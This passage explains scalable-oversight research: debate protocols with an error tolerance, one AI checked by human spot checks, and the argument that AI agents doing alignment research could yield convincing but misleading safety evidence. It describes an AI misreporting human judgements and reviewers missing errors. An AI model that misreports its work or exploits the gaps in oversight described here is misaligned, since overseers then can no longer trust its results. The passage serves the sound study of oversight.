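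A critic of the proposal asked how anyone could measure ε on questions with no known answers. Irving replied that developers can sometimes get better answers by spending more, for example on a team of experts with plenty of time, and compare ordinary judges' answers with those. He also expected developers to set ε partly by trial and error, raising it until the AI system stops making useful progress and then lowering it a little. He conceded that this was not ideal. It finds the largest allowance for error that still lets the AI system make useful progress, and people's real error rate might be higher.

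The same critic worried that arguments about narrow questions might never survive. With 10,000 questions and an ε of 1%, Bob can rewrite 100 answers. If only 40 of the questions are relevant to the contract, he can rewrite the answers to all of them.

Chen and colleagues do without the second debater by using a similar requirement, that the conclusion would survive a small share of wrong answers. One AI can then do the whole analysis while a person spot-checks the human judgements it relies on. If the AI had misreported 1% of those judgements, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, however long the contract. The full method also has to verify the steps between the judgements. Spot checks can detect where the AI misreported what a person would say, but not where the person would be wrong. For those mistakes, Chen and colleagues suggest asking several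 people or rephrasing the question, which helps to the extent that different people or wordings lead to different errors.

### When AI systems do the safety research

Some developers hope to use AI agents to work out how to align the next, more capable generation of AI. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this could produce convincing but badly misleading evidence of safety, even if the agents never try to deceive anyone. Alignment research includes tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, someone has to decide how much a good result on an honesty test reveals about a system's behaviour outside the test.

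People make mistakes on such tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why reviewers might find the agents' mistakes harder to spot:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be those that reviewers miss.
- Agents may make mistakes that no human researcher would, and that reviewers don't think to look for. An agent might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the AI under test.
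- Some solutions may depend on arguments that people can't follow.
- Agents that share training data and internal parameters may make the same mistakes, so their results provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

Treating papers that share an assumption as independent evidence can produce false confidence even when every paper is sound. Suppose the odds of a new system being safe start at one to one, and each of ten papers doubles them. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to one, a 99.9% probability that the system is safe. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption and together amount to only one piece of evidence, the odds are two to one, a probability of 67%.

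In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues worry that in this field the first clear sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system. They see scalable oversight as a leading candidate for training agents to do this work reliably, but think existing methods are incomplete. Breaking a safety assessment into smaller questions still leaves some that need difficult judgements, and current methods have no good way to combine answers whose errors are related.

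One published objection is that reviewers would know some AI-generated research was bad, even if they couldn't tell which, and so would give all of it less weight. A million AI papers might then influence them no more than a few thousand human ones, so the main harm would be lost productivity.

This expectation is reasonable, but a general discount may not be enough when errors are shared. If a reviewer in the example counted each AI paper as half a paper, the odds would still be 32 to one, a probability of 97%. To reach the right figure, the reviewer would have to know that the papers shared an assumption.

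Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight methods on problems whose answers someone already knows. Non-experts could supervise an AI on questions that specialists can answer, or people could use AI to work on research problems that others solved after the AI's training data ended. Either test would let researchers count the errors that reviewers missed.
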